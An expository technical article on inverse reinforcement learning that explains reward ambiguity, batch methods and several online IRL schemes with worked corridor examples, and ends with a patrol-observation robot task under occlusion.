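# Online inverse reinforcement learning: inferring another agent's reward function, and the choice between efficient and human-like inference

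## How a reward function can be recovered from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is after from a record of what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning begins with a reward function, a rule that scores each state or action, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL begins with the behaviour and searches for the reward function that would account for it. In the online form of the problem, the estimate changes while the agent is still acting. Two roles recur: an observer, which watches and infers, and an actor, human or artificial, whose reward is in question. (Most papers write "learner" and "expert", but the actor need not be expert at anything.)

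Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, describe quite different uses of IRL: a remote-controlled helicopter that learned advanced manoeuvres from an expert operator's preferences over 24 features, programs that predict the routes of taxis, and an agent that penetrates a perimeter patrol by first learning what the patrollers prefer. The usual reason for learning a reward instead of copying the behaviour is that behaviour transfers poorly to new conditions. If a dry floor becomes slippery, the old way of crossing it may no longer work, but the reward (reach the door, stay upright) still applies.

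How accurate the recovered reward function has to be depends on its purpose. An engineer who wants to copy the actor can use a wrong reward function if it produces the right behaviour, but an observer trying to learn what a person wants needs the correct one. Skalse and Abate (2024) mainly have the second use in mind in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

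### States, actions and a noisy actor

The standard model of acting step by step is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is the rule by which an actor picks an action in each state. The Q-value of an action is the total reward that the actor can expect from taking it now and acting well afterwards:

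Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states, and V(s′) is the highest Q-value available in s′. An optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q-value in every state. Finding these values requires solving the MDP, typically by sweeping over all the states repeatedly until the values settle. A single sweep takes little computation in a small world, but IRL methods tend to need a great many sweeps.

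Researchers often simplify the reward function to a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w · φ(s). *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses a driving example in which the features φ include whether the car has just hit another and whether it is in the middle lane, and the weights w set how much each feature matters. The observer then has to find a few dozen weights instead of a separate reward for every state.

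Real actors slip, dither and misjudge, so an observer also needs a model of how reward turns into action. The most common one is the Boltzmann policy, under which the chance of an action grows exponentially with its Q-value:

P(a | s) = exp(α Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(α Q(s, b))

The sum in the denominator runs over every action b available to the actor. The confidence parameter α sets how reliably the actor chooses the best action. At α = 0 it chooses at random, and as α grows it takes the best action almost every time. Only differences between Q-values matter, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves the fraction unchanged. Skalse and Abate point out that every IRL method relies on a behavioural model of this kind and that no simple model captures how people choose. This mismatch, called misspecification, can seriously distort the inferred reward.

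### A corridor with two possible goals

For example, an actor stands in the middle cell of a five-cell corridor. The goal is at the left or right end, but the observer does not know which. Each step gives a reward of −1, the walk ends at the goal, and rewards are not discounted.

Suppose the goal is on the left. An actor that steps left reaches it in two steps in total, so that step has a Q-value of −2. An actor that steps right first needs four steps in total, so that step has a Q-value of −4. The gap is 2, as it is in the two neighbouring cells. With α = 1, a Boltzmann actor therefore moves towards its goal with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 0.88, and away from it with probability 0.12.

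Now the actor steps left. By Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies its prior odds on the left goal by the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.88 to 0.12, or about 7.4. If the odds started even, the left goal now has probability 0.88. A second step left multiplies the odds by 7.4 again, to about 55 to 1, and raises the probability to 0.98 before the observer sees whether the actor stops there. If the actor had turned back after the first step, the odds would have returned to even.

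The observer's confidence depends on α as well as on the steps it sees. An observer that sets α to 0.5 reaches only 0.73 after the first step and 0.88 after the second. If it sets α to 0, it learns nothing, no matter how many steps it sees.

### Many rewards, one behaviour

The corridor is easy because the observer starts with two candidates, a list it doesn't have in the general problem. Russell (1998) first posed the general problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it as determining the reward function that the actor is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment.

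Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, framed the question in terms of MDPs. The observer knows the states, actions and transition probabilities, has either the actor's whole policy or a finite set of recorded trajectories, and assumes that the behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell characterised the set of all reward functions that fit the behaviour. This set is very large, a problem they called degeneracy, also known as reward ambiguity.

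The most serious ambiguity comes from the reward function that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and so fits any behaviour. Rescaling causes a milder ambiguity, because doubling all the rewards doesn't change which action is best.

Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), creates a subtler ambiguity. It uses a function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any path the intermediate terms cancel, so the total added depends on where the path starts and ends, not on the route. In the corridor, one could add 1 to the reward for each step left and subtract 1 for each step right, so that a step left has reward 0 and a step right has reward −2. An actor whose goal is on the right still walks right with the same probability, 0.88, because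 it must later undo each step left with a step right, and the two rewards still total −2. An observer who sees only behaviour in this corridor therefore cannot tell whether the actor dislikes all walking or only walking right.

Noise in the actor's choices helps somewhat in recovering the reward. Under the Boltzmann model, a zero reward predicts random choices, so a long run of steps in one direction is evidence against it. An actor with larger rewards at stake also makes fewer mistakes, but an observer can infer the scale of the rewards from this only if it already knows α, because doubling the rewards and halving α gives the same policy. Noise does not remove the ambiguity due to potential shaping. Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping and by a redistribution of reward among an action's possible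 outcomes that leaves its expected reward unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) explains that the Boltzmann policy depends only on the advantage of each action, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average in that state, and shaping does not change the advantage. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite tables of states to continuous ones for a related model of noisy choice, in which the reward is also free to vary wherever the actor never goes.

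Observing the same agent for longer in the same environment does not remove the ambiguity. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 result by Cao and colleagues that combining information from several environments narrows the set of candidate reward functions, which suggests that Russell's phrase "variety of circumstances" matters more to his definition than it might seem. *Learning True Objectives* shows how an observer can also use prior knowledge of the reward's features to identify it more precisely.

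The ambiguity also makes IRL methods harder to score. A learned reward function may look very different from the true one and still describe the actor equally well, or it may differ in only a couple of entries and lead to very bad behaviour. Arora and Doshi therefore discuss a measure they call inverse learning error, which is how far the best policy for the learned reward falls short of the actor's own policy when both are scored with the true reward. A low error means that the learned reward leads to good behaviour, but the observer may still be wrong about the actor's motives.

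### Four batch methods

To settle on one reward function, an observer needs a rule for choosing among the candidates. The four best-known rules all belong to batch IRL, which processes a complete set of recorded behaviour at once.

Ng and Russell's own proposal was to prefer the reward function that makes the observed policy look best by the widest margin. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, write the problem out in full. With a for the action observed in state s, and up to a constant factor, the observer maximises

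Σ ( Q(s, a) − max Q(s, b) ) − λ Σ |R(s)|

where both sums run over the states and the maximum runs over the other actions b. The observed action must be optimal in every state, and the rewards must stay within a fixed bound. The first sum favours rewards under which any departure from the observed policy would be costly. The second, weighted by λ, favours rewards that are zero in most places. This is a convex problem, and a standard solver finished it in 1.65 seconds on a grid of 16 by 16 cells; the best policy for the recovered reward agreed with the true one in 94% of them. The method is fragile in two ways, though. If λ is too large the answer is the zero reward again, and Zhu and colleagues warn that the same is likely to happen when an actor chases one subgoal after another, because no single reward makes all of its moves optimal.

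Abbeel and Ng gave up on finding the true reward. Their method matches the actor's feature expectations, the discounted amount of each feature that a policy π can expect to accumulate:

μ(π) = expected value of Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)

The value of a policy is then w · μ(π). If the observer finds a policy whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the actor's, that policy's value is within ε of the actor's for any weights of length at most 1, so the observer can match the actor's performance without knowing the true weights. In each round, the algorithm picks the weights for which the actor outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, solves the MDP for those weights, and adds the resulting policy to the list. It stops when the margin falls below ε. This is enough for imitation, but the method need not recover the true weights, which an observer needs in order to know what the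 actor is trying to achieve.

Ramachandran and Amir kept all the candidates and attached probabilities to them. In Bayesian IRL, a prior P(R) over reward functions combines with the Boltzmann model of each observed action:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(R) × Π P(aᵢ | sᵢ, R)

The product runs over the observed pairs of state and action. The calculation is the same as in the corridor example, except that the space of all reward functions replaces the list of two goals. That space can't be listed, so a program has to sample from it. The program repeatedly proposes a move from the current candidate reward function to a neighbouring one, and accepts or rejects the move according to how probable the new candidate is. Judging a candidate requires computing its optimal Q-values, which Ramachandran and Amir call "an expensive operation". They reduce the computation by keeping the current policy and repairing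 it when a move makes it suboptimal. Repeated planning was still a bottleneck, and *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced a new sampler, ValueWalk, to address it.

The Bayesian method's extra computation lets it represent uncertainty about the reward and tolerate some mistakes by the actor. On random MDPs of 10 to 1,000 states, with simulated actors that were good but not optimal, Ramachandran and Amir's estimates came closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm. They also proved that an observer that has to act on its uncertain estimate does best, in expectation, by planning for the average of the candidate rewards. Ng and Russell's margin method is a special case of Bayesian inference. If the actor's policy is optimal and fully known, the method returns the most probable reward under a prior that expects most rewards to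 be near zero. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) showed that most earlier IRL algorithms can also be described as finding the most probable reward under some prior. The margin and the preference for sparse rewards are therefore assumptions about what actors tend to want, which a Bayesian observer has to state explicitly.

Maximum-entropy IRL is the work of Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Many distributions over paths match the observed feature counts, and their rule selects the one that is otherwise as noncommittal as possible. When actions have certain outcomes, the probability of a path ζ is

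P(ζ | w) = exp(w · f(ζ)) / Z(w)

where f(ζ) adds up the features along the path and Z(w) makes the probabilities sum to 1. To fit the weights, the observer compares the feature counts in the record with those that the present weights predict, and nudges the weights until the two agree.

The formula resembles the Boltzmann policy but compares whole paths instead of single actions. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. A Boltzmann actor first chooses between two roads, so the separate route gets a probability of 50% and the others 25% each. The path model gives each route a third. Ziebart and colleagues tested both models on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, over a network of about 300,000 road segments. The most likely route under the path model shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, against 77.3%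 for the Boltzmann action model and 72.4% for a simple estimate of the fastest route. The gain over the action model is statistically significant but small. This suggests that the many online schemes that use the action model, because it lets them score each action as it arrives, may lose little accuracy by doing so.

*Offline Inverse RL*, by Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, belongs to a line of work that estimates the entire set of feasible rewards and leaves choosing one for later.

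### What changes when the observer cannot wait

Online IRL updates its estimate of the reward function as observations arrive, without rerunning on all the past data. This is useful for a robot that shares a kitchen with a person, because it has to predict which cupboard the person is heading for before the person gets there. Lazzati and colleagues use "online" differently, for an observer that can interact with the environment and question the actor at will.

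Batch methods are poorly suited to online inference. The basic margin method needs an action for every state, but an actor halfway through a task has visited only a few. Feature matching uses averages over finished trajectories. A Bayesian sampler explores candidate reward functions under a distribution that changes with each new action, and maximum-entropy IRL has to recompute its expected feature counts over the whole planning space each time the weights change. An observer could rerun any of these methods after every step, but over 1,000 steps it would process about 500,000 observations in total, because each run starts again from the first observation, and it would also have to repeat the planning on each run.

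Bayes' rule is already incremental, since the posterior after one step serves as the prior for the next. In the corridor, the observer needs to remember only the current odds, and it can compute the Q-values for both goals before the actor moves. The difficulty comes from the number of candidate reward functions. On a grid of 256 cells where each cell either carries a reward or does not, there are 2²⁵⁶ possible reward functions, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros, and each has its own Q-values.

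In an approach between these extremes, Ziebart and colleagues learned taxi drivers' general preferences from stored data, then inferred a driver's destination from the part of the route already driven. The slow, general part of the inference happens beforehand, so while the actor moves, the observer only has to infer which of a short list of goals the actor has. However, the observer cannot discover a preference that it did not learn beforehand.

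### Efficient for whom, intuitive to whom

"Efficient" can refer to three different quantities, and claims that one scheme is more efficient than another often go wrong by confusing them. Computation per update is the work the observer does for each new observation, and it determines whether a robot can keep up with a person. Memory is what the observer must store between updates. The number of observations needed is how much behaviour the observer must see before its estimate is good. This last measure is closely related to regret, the total reward an online learner loses compared with one that knew the true reward function from the start.

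An observer can be efficient in its use of evidence, computation or memory without being efficient in all three. One that stores every step and reruns full Bayesian inference uses all its evidence, but needs a lot of computation and memory. One that keeps only a running average of features needs almost no memory, but loses the order of events, which may have been informative. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of demonstrations sufficient for their method depends on the number of features k, roughly as k log k, and not on the number of states. The computation still depends on the number of states, because each round solves an MDP over all of them. Arora and Doshi list the disproportionate growth of computation with problem size among the central difficulties of the field.

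"Intuitive" also has two meanings. It can mean that an inference scheme's designers modelled it on how people understand each other. Psychologists call the human ability to attribute goals, beliefs and desires to others theory of mind. One influential account of this ability, inverse planning, holds that people ask which goal would have led a planner to act as they saw it act. "Intuitive" can also mean that people can readily anticipate and check a scheme's conclusions. A program that closely copies human reasoning might still baffle the person using it. A program may also be easy to follow without drawing on psychology, for instance because it revises one conclusion at a time.

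Human-like inference may be as fast as fitting a vector of weights, even though imagining another mind, with its limited foresight and false starts, seems like more work. The observer in the corridor example is quick because it assumes that the actor has one of two goals, plans sensibly, and errs at a known rate. People make similar assumptions about everyone they watch, and strong assumptions reduce both the computation and the number of observations needed, as long as they are true. Whether human-like inference is less efficient therefore has to be determined for each scheme, with computation, memory and the number of observations assessed separately.

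## Updating the reward after every observed action

An observer that can't track the probability of every possible reward function can instead keep a single estimate and adjust it a little after each action. Li and Burdick (2017) designed such a method in *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration* for long-term observation, as with a service robot that adapts to its owner's preferences or a system that monitors a person's movement for signs of ill health. The observations never stop and the person's preferences may change, so they rule out storing everything and refitting the reward on demand.

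### Predict, observe, adjust

A vector of parameters θ determines the reward function. The parameters may be the weights of a linear reward or those of a neural network. For each new action, the observer computes the Q-values under its current θ and turns them into a prediction with the Boltzmann policy. It then sees which action a the actor takes in state s, and moves θ in the direction that would have made that action more probable:

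θ ← θ + η ∇L(θ), where L(θ) = log P(a | s, θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the move, and the gradient ∇L(θ) lists how fast L rises with each parameter. For a Boltzmann policy with confidence α, the gradient is

∇L(θ) = α ( ∇Q(s, a) − Σ P(b | s, θ) ∇Q(s, b) )

The sum runs over all available actions b. The bracket is the effect of θ on the value of the observed action minus its average effect on the values of the actions the observer expected. If the observer was almost certain of the action, the two terms nearly cancel and θ hardly changes. A surprising action changes it more. The observer then discards the action.

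In the corridor, one parameter θ can represent the reward, with a step left worth 2θ more than a step right. Setting θ = 1 gives the same predictions as a goal on the left, and θ = −1 gives the same predictions as a goal on the right. With α = 1, the predicted probability of "left" is 1 / (1 + e^(−2θ)), and the gradient after a step left is twice the probability the observer had assigned to "right".

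The observer starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5, so it gives "left" a probability of 0.50. When the actor steps left, the gradient is 2 × 0.50 = 1, which raises θ to 0.5 and the predicted probability of another left step to 0.73. After a second left step, the gradient is 2 × 0.27 = 0.54, which raises θ to 0.77 and the prediction to 0.82. A Bayesian observer given that the goal was at one end or the other would have predicted 0.79 after the first step and 0.87 after the second. It also represents its uncertainty, while the gradient observer keeps only its current best guess.

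The gradient observer is also sensitive to the order of actions. If the actor steps left and then right, Bayes' rule returns to even odds. The gradient observer ends at θ = −0.23 and gives "left" a probability of only 0.39, because it had given the step right a lower probability than the step left and so made a larger update. With a learning rate of 0.05, the same two steps leave the probability of "left" at 0.499. An observer with a small learning rate therefore weights old and new evidence almost equally but needs many observations, while one with a large learning rate follows a change of preference quickly but overreacts to slips.

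### Differentiating through a maximum

The corridor calculation took the slopes of the Q-values as given. In general the observer has to compute them, and the Bellman equation makes this difficult. An action's Q-value depends on V(s′), the highest Q-value in the next state, and a maximum is not differentiable everywhere.

Suppose a step left from the middle of the corridor is worth −3 + θ and a step right is worth −3 − θ, which gives the familiar −2 and −4 when θ is 1. The value of the middle cell is the larger of these, −3 + |θ|. It falls as θ rises towards 0 and then climbs, so it has no defined slope at θ = 0, where the observer starts. Every Q-value that depends on the middle cell has the same kink. An earlier method used subgradients, which stand in for the slope at a kink, but Li and Burdick object that the method can't compute gradients everywhere.

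Their solution is to replace the maximum with a smooth function that comes close to it. They tried two, the p-norm and a generalised soft-maximum:

max Q ≈ ( Σ Qᵏ )^(1/k)  or  max Q ≈ (1/k) log Σ exp(kQ)

For the values 2 and 4, the p-norm gives 4.47 at k = 2 and 4.0004 at k = 10. The soft-maximum gives 4.13 at k = 1 and matches the true maximum to nine decimal places at k = 10. Both always overestimate the maximum, and Li and Burdick proved that the error shrinks towards zero as k grows. The p-norm works only for positive values, so the observer would have to shift the corridor's negative Q-values before using it. The soft-maximum works for negative values too. Its error is largest when actions tie. With four equally good actions and k = 100, it overestimates by 0.014. This error then compounds from state to state, by up to a factor of ten at a discount factor of 0.9.

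With the soft-maximum in place, every value has a slope:

∇V(s) = Σ w(a) ∇Q(s, a), where w(a) = exp(k Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(k Q(s, b))

∇Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) ( ∇R(s′) + γ ∇V(s′) )

Each state's gradient depends on the gradients of neighbouring states, just as its value depends on their values, so the observer can compute the gradients with the same kind of repeated sweeps over the states. *Bellman Gradient Iteration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Sui and Burdick, 2017) introduced this method, called Bellman Gradient Iteration, for batch IRL. At θ = 0 in the corridor, the weights w are equal, so the slopes of +1 and −1 cancel and the middle cell's slope is 0.

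If the reward is linear, ∇R(s′) is the feature vector φ(s′), and ∇Q(s, a) is the discounted total of each feature that the actor can expect after taking a. The update shifts the weights by the difference between the features that the observed action leads to and the features that the predicted actions lead to on average. Abbeel and Ng matched the same kind of feature totals, but over whole demonstrations.

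The choice of k also changes the model of the actor. When k is small, routes other than the best one contribute to a Q-value, and Li and Burdick note that the model then resembles maximum-entropy IRL. As k grows, the model approaches the one Ramachandran and Amir used. In their experiments, Li and Burdick set k to 100, which closely approximates a true maximum. They set the confidence parameter to 1 because they had no better information.

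### A car park, coloured objects and a cleaning robot

In the first simulation, a robot watches cars in a car park behind a shop and tries to work out where the exit is. The car park is a 10 × 10 grid in which the exit corner has a reward of 1 and every other cell has a reward of 0. A random move replaces the driver's chosen move 30% of the time. The second simulation has two coloured objects on a grid of the same size. Cells near one colour have a negative reward, unless they are also near another colour, which makes the reward positive.

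Li and Burdick generated 150,000 state-action pairs in each world and ran the algorithm from 30 random starting values of θ at once. After each observation they took the candidate with the highest likelihood and computed the correlation between its rewards and the true ones. They repeated this for both smooth maxima and for both linear and small neural network rewards. Correlation is a sensible measure because it ignores the scale and zero point of the rewards, which are hard to infer from behaviour.

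The correlation rose as observations accumulated. It is less clear whether linear rewards or neural networks learned faster, because the text reports that linear rewards did, while the caption for the car-park results reports that neural networks did. The number of observations was very large partly because the learning rates were low, at 0.00001 for the linear rewards and 0.001 for the networks. At 0.00001, the observer in the corridor would need to see about 210,000 consecutive steps to the left to bring θ from 0 to 1, compared with four at a rate of 0.5. This comparison is rough because gradients differ in size from one problem to another. The tests show that the estimates improve with data, but they do not compare the method with a batch method on the same observations.

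The third simulation is closer to a practical use. Most cleaning robots cover a home evenly, although some areas get dirtier than others. Li and Burdick simulated 5,000 actions of a person in a room with walls and furniture, divided into a 16 × 16 grid. The robot watched intermittently, learned a reward function from ten starts, and used it to decide where to clean more. Li and Burdick measured the robot's energy use by the number of sweeps it took to clean every cell. With a neural-network reward, the robot used less energy than one that cleaned evenly, and it saved more when the true reward was less even. They claim no energy saving for the linear reward. The experiment shows that the robot can benefit from a good estimate of the person's reward function, but it assumes that dirt is distributed exactly like that function.

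### What each update costs

Li and Burdick say the scheme needs little storage and computation. The observer's memory use does stay constant however long it watches, because it keeps only the latest action and the parameters for each start.

This saving is of limited value, though, because under the Boltzmann model the likelihood of a record depends only on how often the actor took each action in each state. On a 10 × 10 grid with four actions, 400 counters can hold all the evidence, whether there are 150,000 observations or 150 million. Li and Burdick's method needs more working memory than that because its table of Q-value gradients has an entry for every combination of state, action and parameter, which comes to 40,000 entries for the linear reward in the car park.

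Each update takes a lot of computation, though the amount does not grow over time. For every new action and every starting point, the algorithm solves the MDP and then runs Bellman Gradient Iteration. With 150,000 actions and 30 starting points, it does this 4.5 million times. The experiments measure accuracy and cleaning energy, but not running time.

The batch version by Li and colleagues also plans once per adjustment, but each adjustment uses the whole record, and extra observations add little work once the Q-values are computed. With 30 starts and, say, 1,000 adjustments each, it would plan 30,000 times, 1/150 as many as the online version. The online version is the better choice only if the observer needs a fresh estimate after nearly every action, since rerunning the batch method after each one would take 4.5 billion rounds of planning.

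An observer with counters can do better by making one adjustment on the whole record after each action. This would require the same amount of planning as Li and Burdick's scheme and lose no evidence. If the actor's preferences drift, the observer can gradually reduce the weight of old counts. The case for discarding each action is therefore weak in small worlds. In large worlds, both the counters and the planning become impractical.

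Planning becomes impractical as the number of quantities needed to describe a state grows. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that each sweep takes work proportional to the number of states times the number of actions, and that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With ten cells per dimension, representing a position on a floor takes 100 states, while representing the joint positions of a six-joint robot arm takes a million, without including the joints' speeds. The sweeps also require the transition probabilities, which an observer usually has to estimate separately outside textbook problems.

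The convergence guarantee is also limited. Li and Burdick proved that if k is large enough and θ starts in the region around a local optimum, the approximate gradient leads to a point whose likelihood is close to that of the optimum. They proved this for a single state-action pair and asserted that the general case follows easily. But the likelihood of a single action may have no optimum. In the corridor, a step left becomes ever more probable as θ grows, so repeating the update on that step alone would increase θ without limit. The estimate stays finite only because the actor sometimes steps right.

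Running the algorithm from many starting points helps it avoid poor local optima, but the observer then has to choose among the resulting candidates. The algorithm picks the one with the highest likelihood, which it computes from the latest action alone. After a step left in the corridor, it therefore picks the candidate with the largest θ, even if earlier behaviour was strong evidence against that candidate. Keeping a running total of the log-likelihood for each start would require storing only one extra number per candidate and would make the choice much more reliable.

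### Correcting mistakes, or waiting for the end of an episode

In 2011, Jin and colleagues published a method that updates the reward after each observed action, although Li and Burdick knew of no previous work that solved the problem online in this way. *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2018) describes the method's update rule. The observer begins with the same small reward in every state. For each observed state-action pair, it solves the MDP under its current reward and finds the action it would have predicted. It then adds to the reward an amount proportional to the difference in expected value between the observed and predicted actions.

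When the observed action matches the predicted one, the reward update is zero. Jin and colleagues' observer therefore learns only from wrong predictions, while Li and Burdick's also gains confidence from correct ones. Jin and colleagues' observer has a simpler model of the actor, with no noise parameter to set, but it can't treat an odd action as a probable slip by the actor. It doesn't save any planning, because it has to solve the MDP to check each prediction.

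Rhinehart and Kitani (2016), in *First-Person Activity Forecasting with Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, updated the reward less often and worked with real people. Volunteers wore cameras on their hats in two homes, two offices and a laboratory while following scripts they had helped write for everyday activities, such as fetching a snack from the kitchen and eating it at the dining table. The recordings contain about 200 such activities. The system, DARKO, starts without a map, a list of states or a list of goals and builds all three from the video. Each state consists of the wearer's location, what they are holding and the kind of room they last stopped in.

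DARKO treats every stop as the achievement of a goal and updates the reward only then. The average activity lasts 21.4 seconds. At each update it solves a softened version of the MDP, compares the features of the completed episode with those that the current reward predicts, and shifts the weights by a multiple of the difference. Between updates it still revises its forecast of the wearer's destination at every step:

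P(g | path so far) ∝ P(g) exp( V(now, g) − V(start, g) )

Here V(now, g) is the value of the wearer's present position if the goal is g, so a goal becomes more probable as the wearer makes progress towards it. A person's destination may change within a minute, but the preferences behind it usually last much longer, so the system loses little by waiting until the end of an episode to revise them. The system can't forecast a destination where the wearer has never stopped.

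Rhinehart and Kitani scored each method by the average probability it gave to the true goal. DARKO scored between 0.38 and 0.67 in the five places and beat every alternative in all of them, by about 0.05 on average over the best alternative in each place. Replacing the automatic detection of goals and actions with hand-made labels raised DARKO's score by 0.27 on average. In this experiment, detecting goals and actions correctly therefore mattered over five times as much as the choice of inference method. Simulations like Li and Burdick's, in which the observer always knows the state and the action, leave out detection errors.

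### Updating without solving the MDP each time

By 2026 researchers had several ways to avoid planning from scratch at every update. In the companion paper *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation*, Li and Burdick (2017) chose their functions so that the Bellman equation holds by construction and doesn't have to be solved. Their method's running time grows with the number of actions instead of the number of states, and they applied it to the movements of patients with spinal cord injuries.

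Liu and Zhu (2024), in *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the planning but did only one step of it per observation. Their observer improves its policy once, adjusts the reward once, and waits for the next action. The reward changes more and more slowly, so the policy has time to catch up. (Liu and Zhu write that earlier methods had to wait for a complete trajectory. The methods of Jin and colleagues and of Li and Burdick are counterexamples.)

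Unfinished trajectories pose a further problem. An observer that compares one with an equally short simulated trajectory treats the latest action as the last and ignores where the actor may be heading. Liu and Zhu's observer completes the trajectory by simulating its own policy from the actor's current position, then compares the result with a full simulation from the start. It also begins with a prior it learned from 50 related tasks.

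On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with an unknown target speed, the observer came close to the expert's performance after 400 of 1,000 steps. Without the prior it needed more than 900 steps, and with the shorter comparison it never reached that level. Much of the observer's fast inference therefore depends on what it learned beforehand from related tasks. The test tasks had target speeds between 1.5 and 2.0, well inside the related tasks' range of 0 to 3, so the experiment doesn't show how well the observer would do with an actor unlike any it had seen.

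Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, brought neural-network rewards and maximum-entropy IRL into the online setting. They were motivated by adversarial problems, such as a target trying to infer the goal of a radar during a chase. Maximum-entropy IRL is hard to run online because its likelihood contains the logarithm of a sum over whole paths, which doesn't split into one term per observation. They proved that, if costs are bounded, a simpler loss is an upper bound on the original. This loss adds up one term per observation, which is the cost of what the actor did minus the cost of a sample from the observer's own policy.

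Each observation then triggers one Newton step, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. A matrix stores the curvature accumulated over successive updates, much as a Kalman filter (a standard tool for tracking moving objects) carries forward its uncertainty. The matrix acts as an adjustable learning rate, so there is no need to set one by hand. A planner computes the observer's own policy by sampling possible futures over a short horizon instead of solving the whole MDP.

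Averaged over training, with the expert's reward as 1, the method scored 0.99 on balancing a pole on a cart and 0.68 on driving a car out of a valley. The best of five competing methods scored 0.95 and 0.25. On a hopping robot, the method's lead was negligible, at 0.803 to 0.799. When Ghanem and colleagues made four of the competing methods update after every sample too, those methods' scores on the pole fell to between 0.49 and 0.84, so updating more often isn't enough to turn a batch method into a good online one. However, on these benchmarks the observer sees the same recorded trajectory in every episode. The pole was the only task it learned from behaviour it had seen once, because it converged there within the first episode.

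The curvature matrix also limits the size of the reward model, because the number of entries in the matrix grows with the square of the number of parameters. The radar experiment used a network with about 640 parameters, so its matrix had about 410,000 entries. A network with a million parameters would need a matrix with a trillion entries. Ghanem and colleagues suggest standard approximations to the matrix but leave testing them to future work.

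Batch research is moving in the same direction. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) describes a progression from nested loops, which solve a full planning problem for each reward, to single loops, which take one or a few policy steps, and then to methods without such a loop. *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (2026) describes a similar progression for linear systems and replaces the repeated policy and value updates with a convex optimisation problem. The loop-free method starts from a set of recorded demonstrations, so removing the loop reduces the computation needed to fit a reward but does not by itself provide a way to revise that reward after the next action.

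## A robot that learns from a patrol it can only partly see

An observer that updates its reward estimate after each action, as in Jin and colleagues' method, learns nothing while a wall hides the actor. *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Occlusion* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2019) presents a method for an observer that may miss most of what the actor does. The method updates the estimate after each short stretch of behaviour and fills in the steps the observer missed.

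The test task comes from *Multi-Robot Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Occlusion with Interactions* (Bogert and Doshi, 2014). Two robots patrol a building's hallways in a fixed cycle. A third robot, the observer, waits in a side room and watches through an open door. It has to reach a goal elsewhere on the floor without either patroller spotting it. Each patroller can see about three grid cells ahead. The observer knows the map and how the patrollers can move, but not where they turn around.

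The observer watches the patrollers and infers a reward function for each. It solves their MDPs to obtain their policies, then predicts both patrollers' movements from where it last saw them. It then plans its own route in an MDP that includes time in the state and penalises being within a patroller's view. If it finds a safe time to leave, it waits until then and goes; otherwise, it keeps watching.

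Speed matters because the patrollers don't pause, repeat a move or answer questions, and the observer can't influence them. Bogert and Doshi's *Scaling Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Multiple Robots under Occlusion* describes a later version of the task with a 25-minute limit, where a run that reached the limit counted as a failure. The observer watched for at most 6 minutes and spent about 8 to 10 on inference and planning, which left the rest for waiting and crossing. The patrollers' preferences stay the same throughout, so a late estimate may be as accurate as an early one, but it is useless if there is no time left to act on it. No person has to understand the inference, because only the observer's own planner uses the result.

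### Learning in sessions

Arora and colleagues' framework, incremental IRL (I2RL), divides learning into sessions. Session i takes the actor's MDP without its reward function, the new demonstration Xᵢ and the previous reward estimate, and returns a revised estimate:

(MDP without R, Xᵢ, R̂ᵢ₋₁) → R̂ᵢ

A demonstration is a set of trajectories, and may be as short as a single action. The observer discards the demonstration after the session, but it can keep a summary of what it has seen. In Arora and colleagues' own method, the summary is a running average of each feature and the number of trajectories so far, which the observer keeps along with its reward weights. The hallway task has six features, one for moving to a new cell and five for turning around in different regions, so the observer needs to keep only 13 numbers for each patroller.

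Sessions can continue indefinitely, or they can end when the log-likelihood of the behaviour seen so far stops changing much:

| LLᵢ − LLᵢ₋₁ | ≤ ρ

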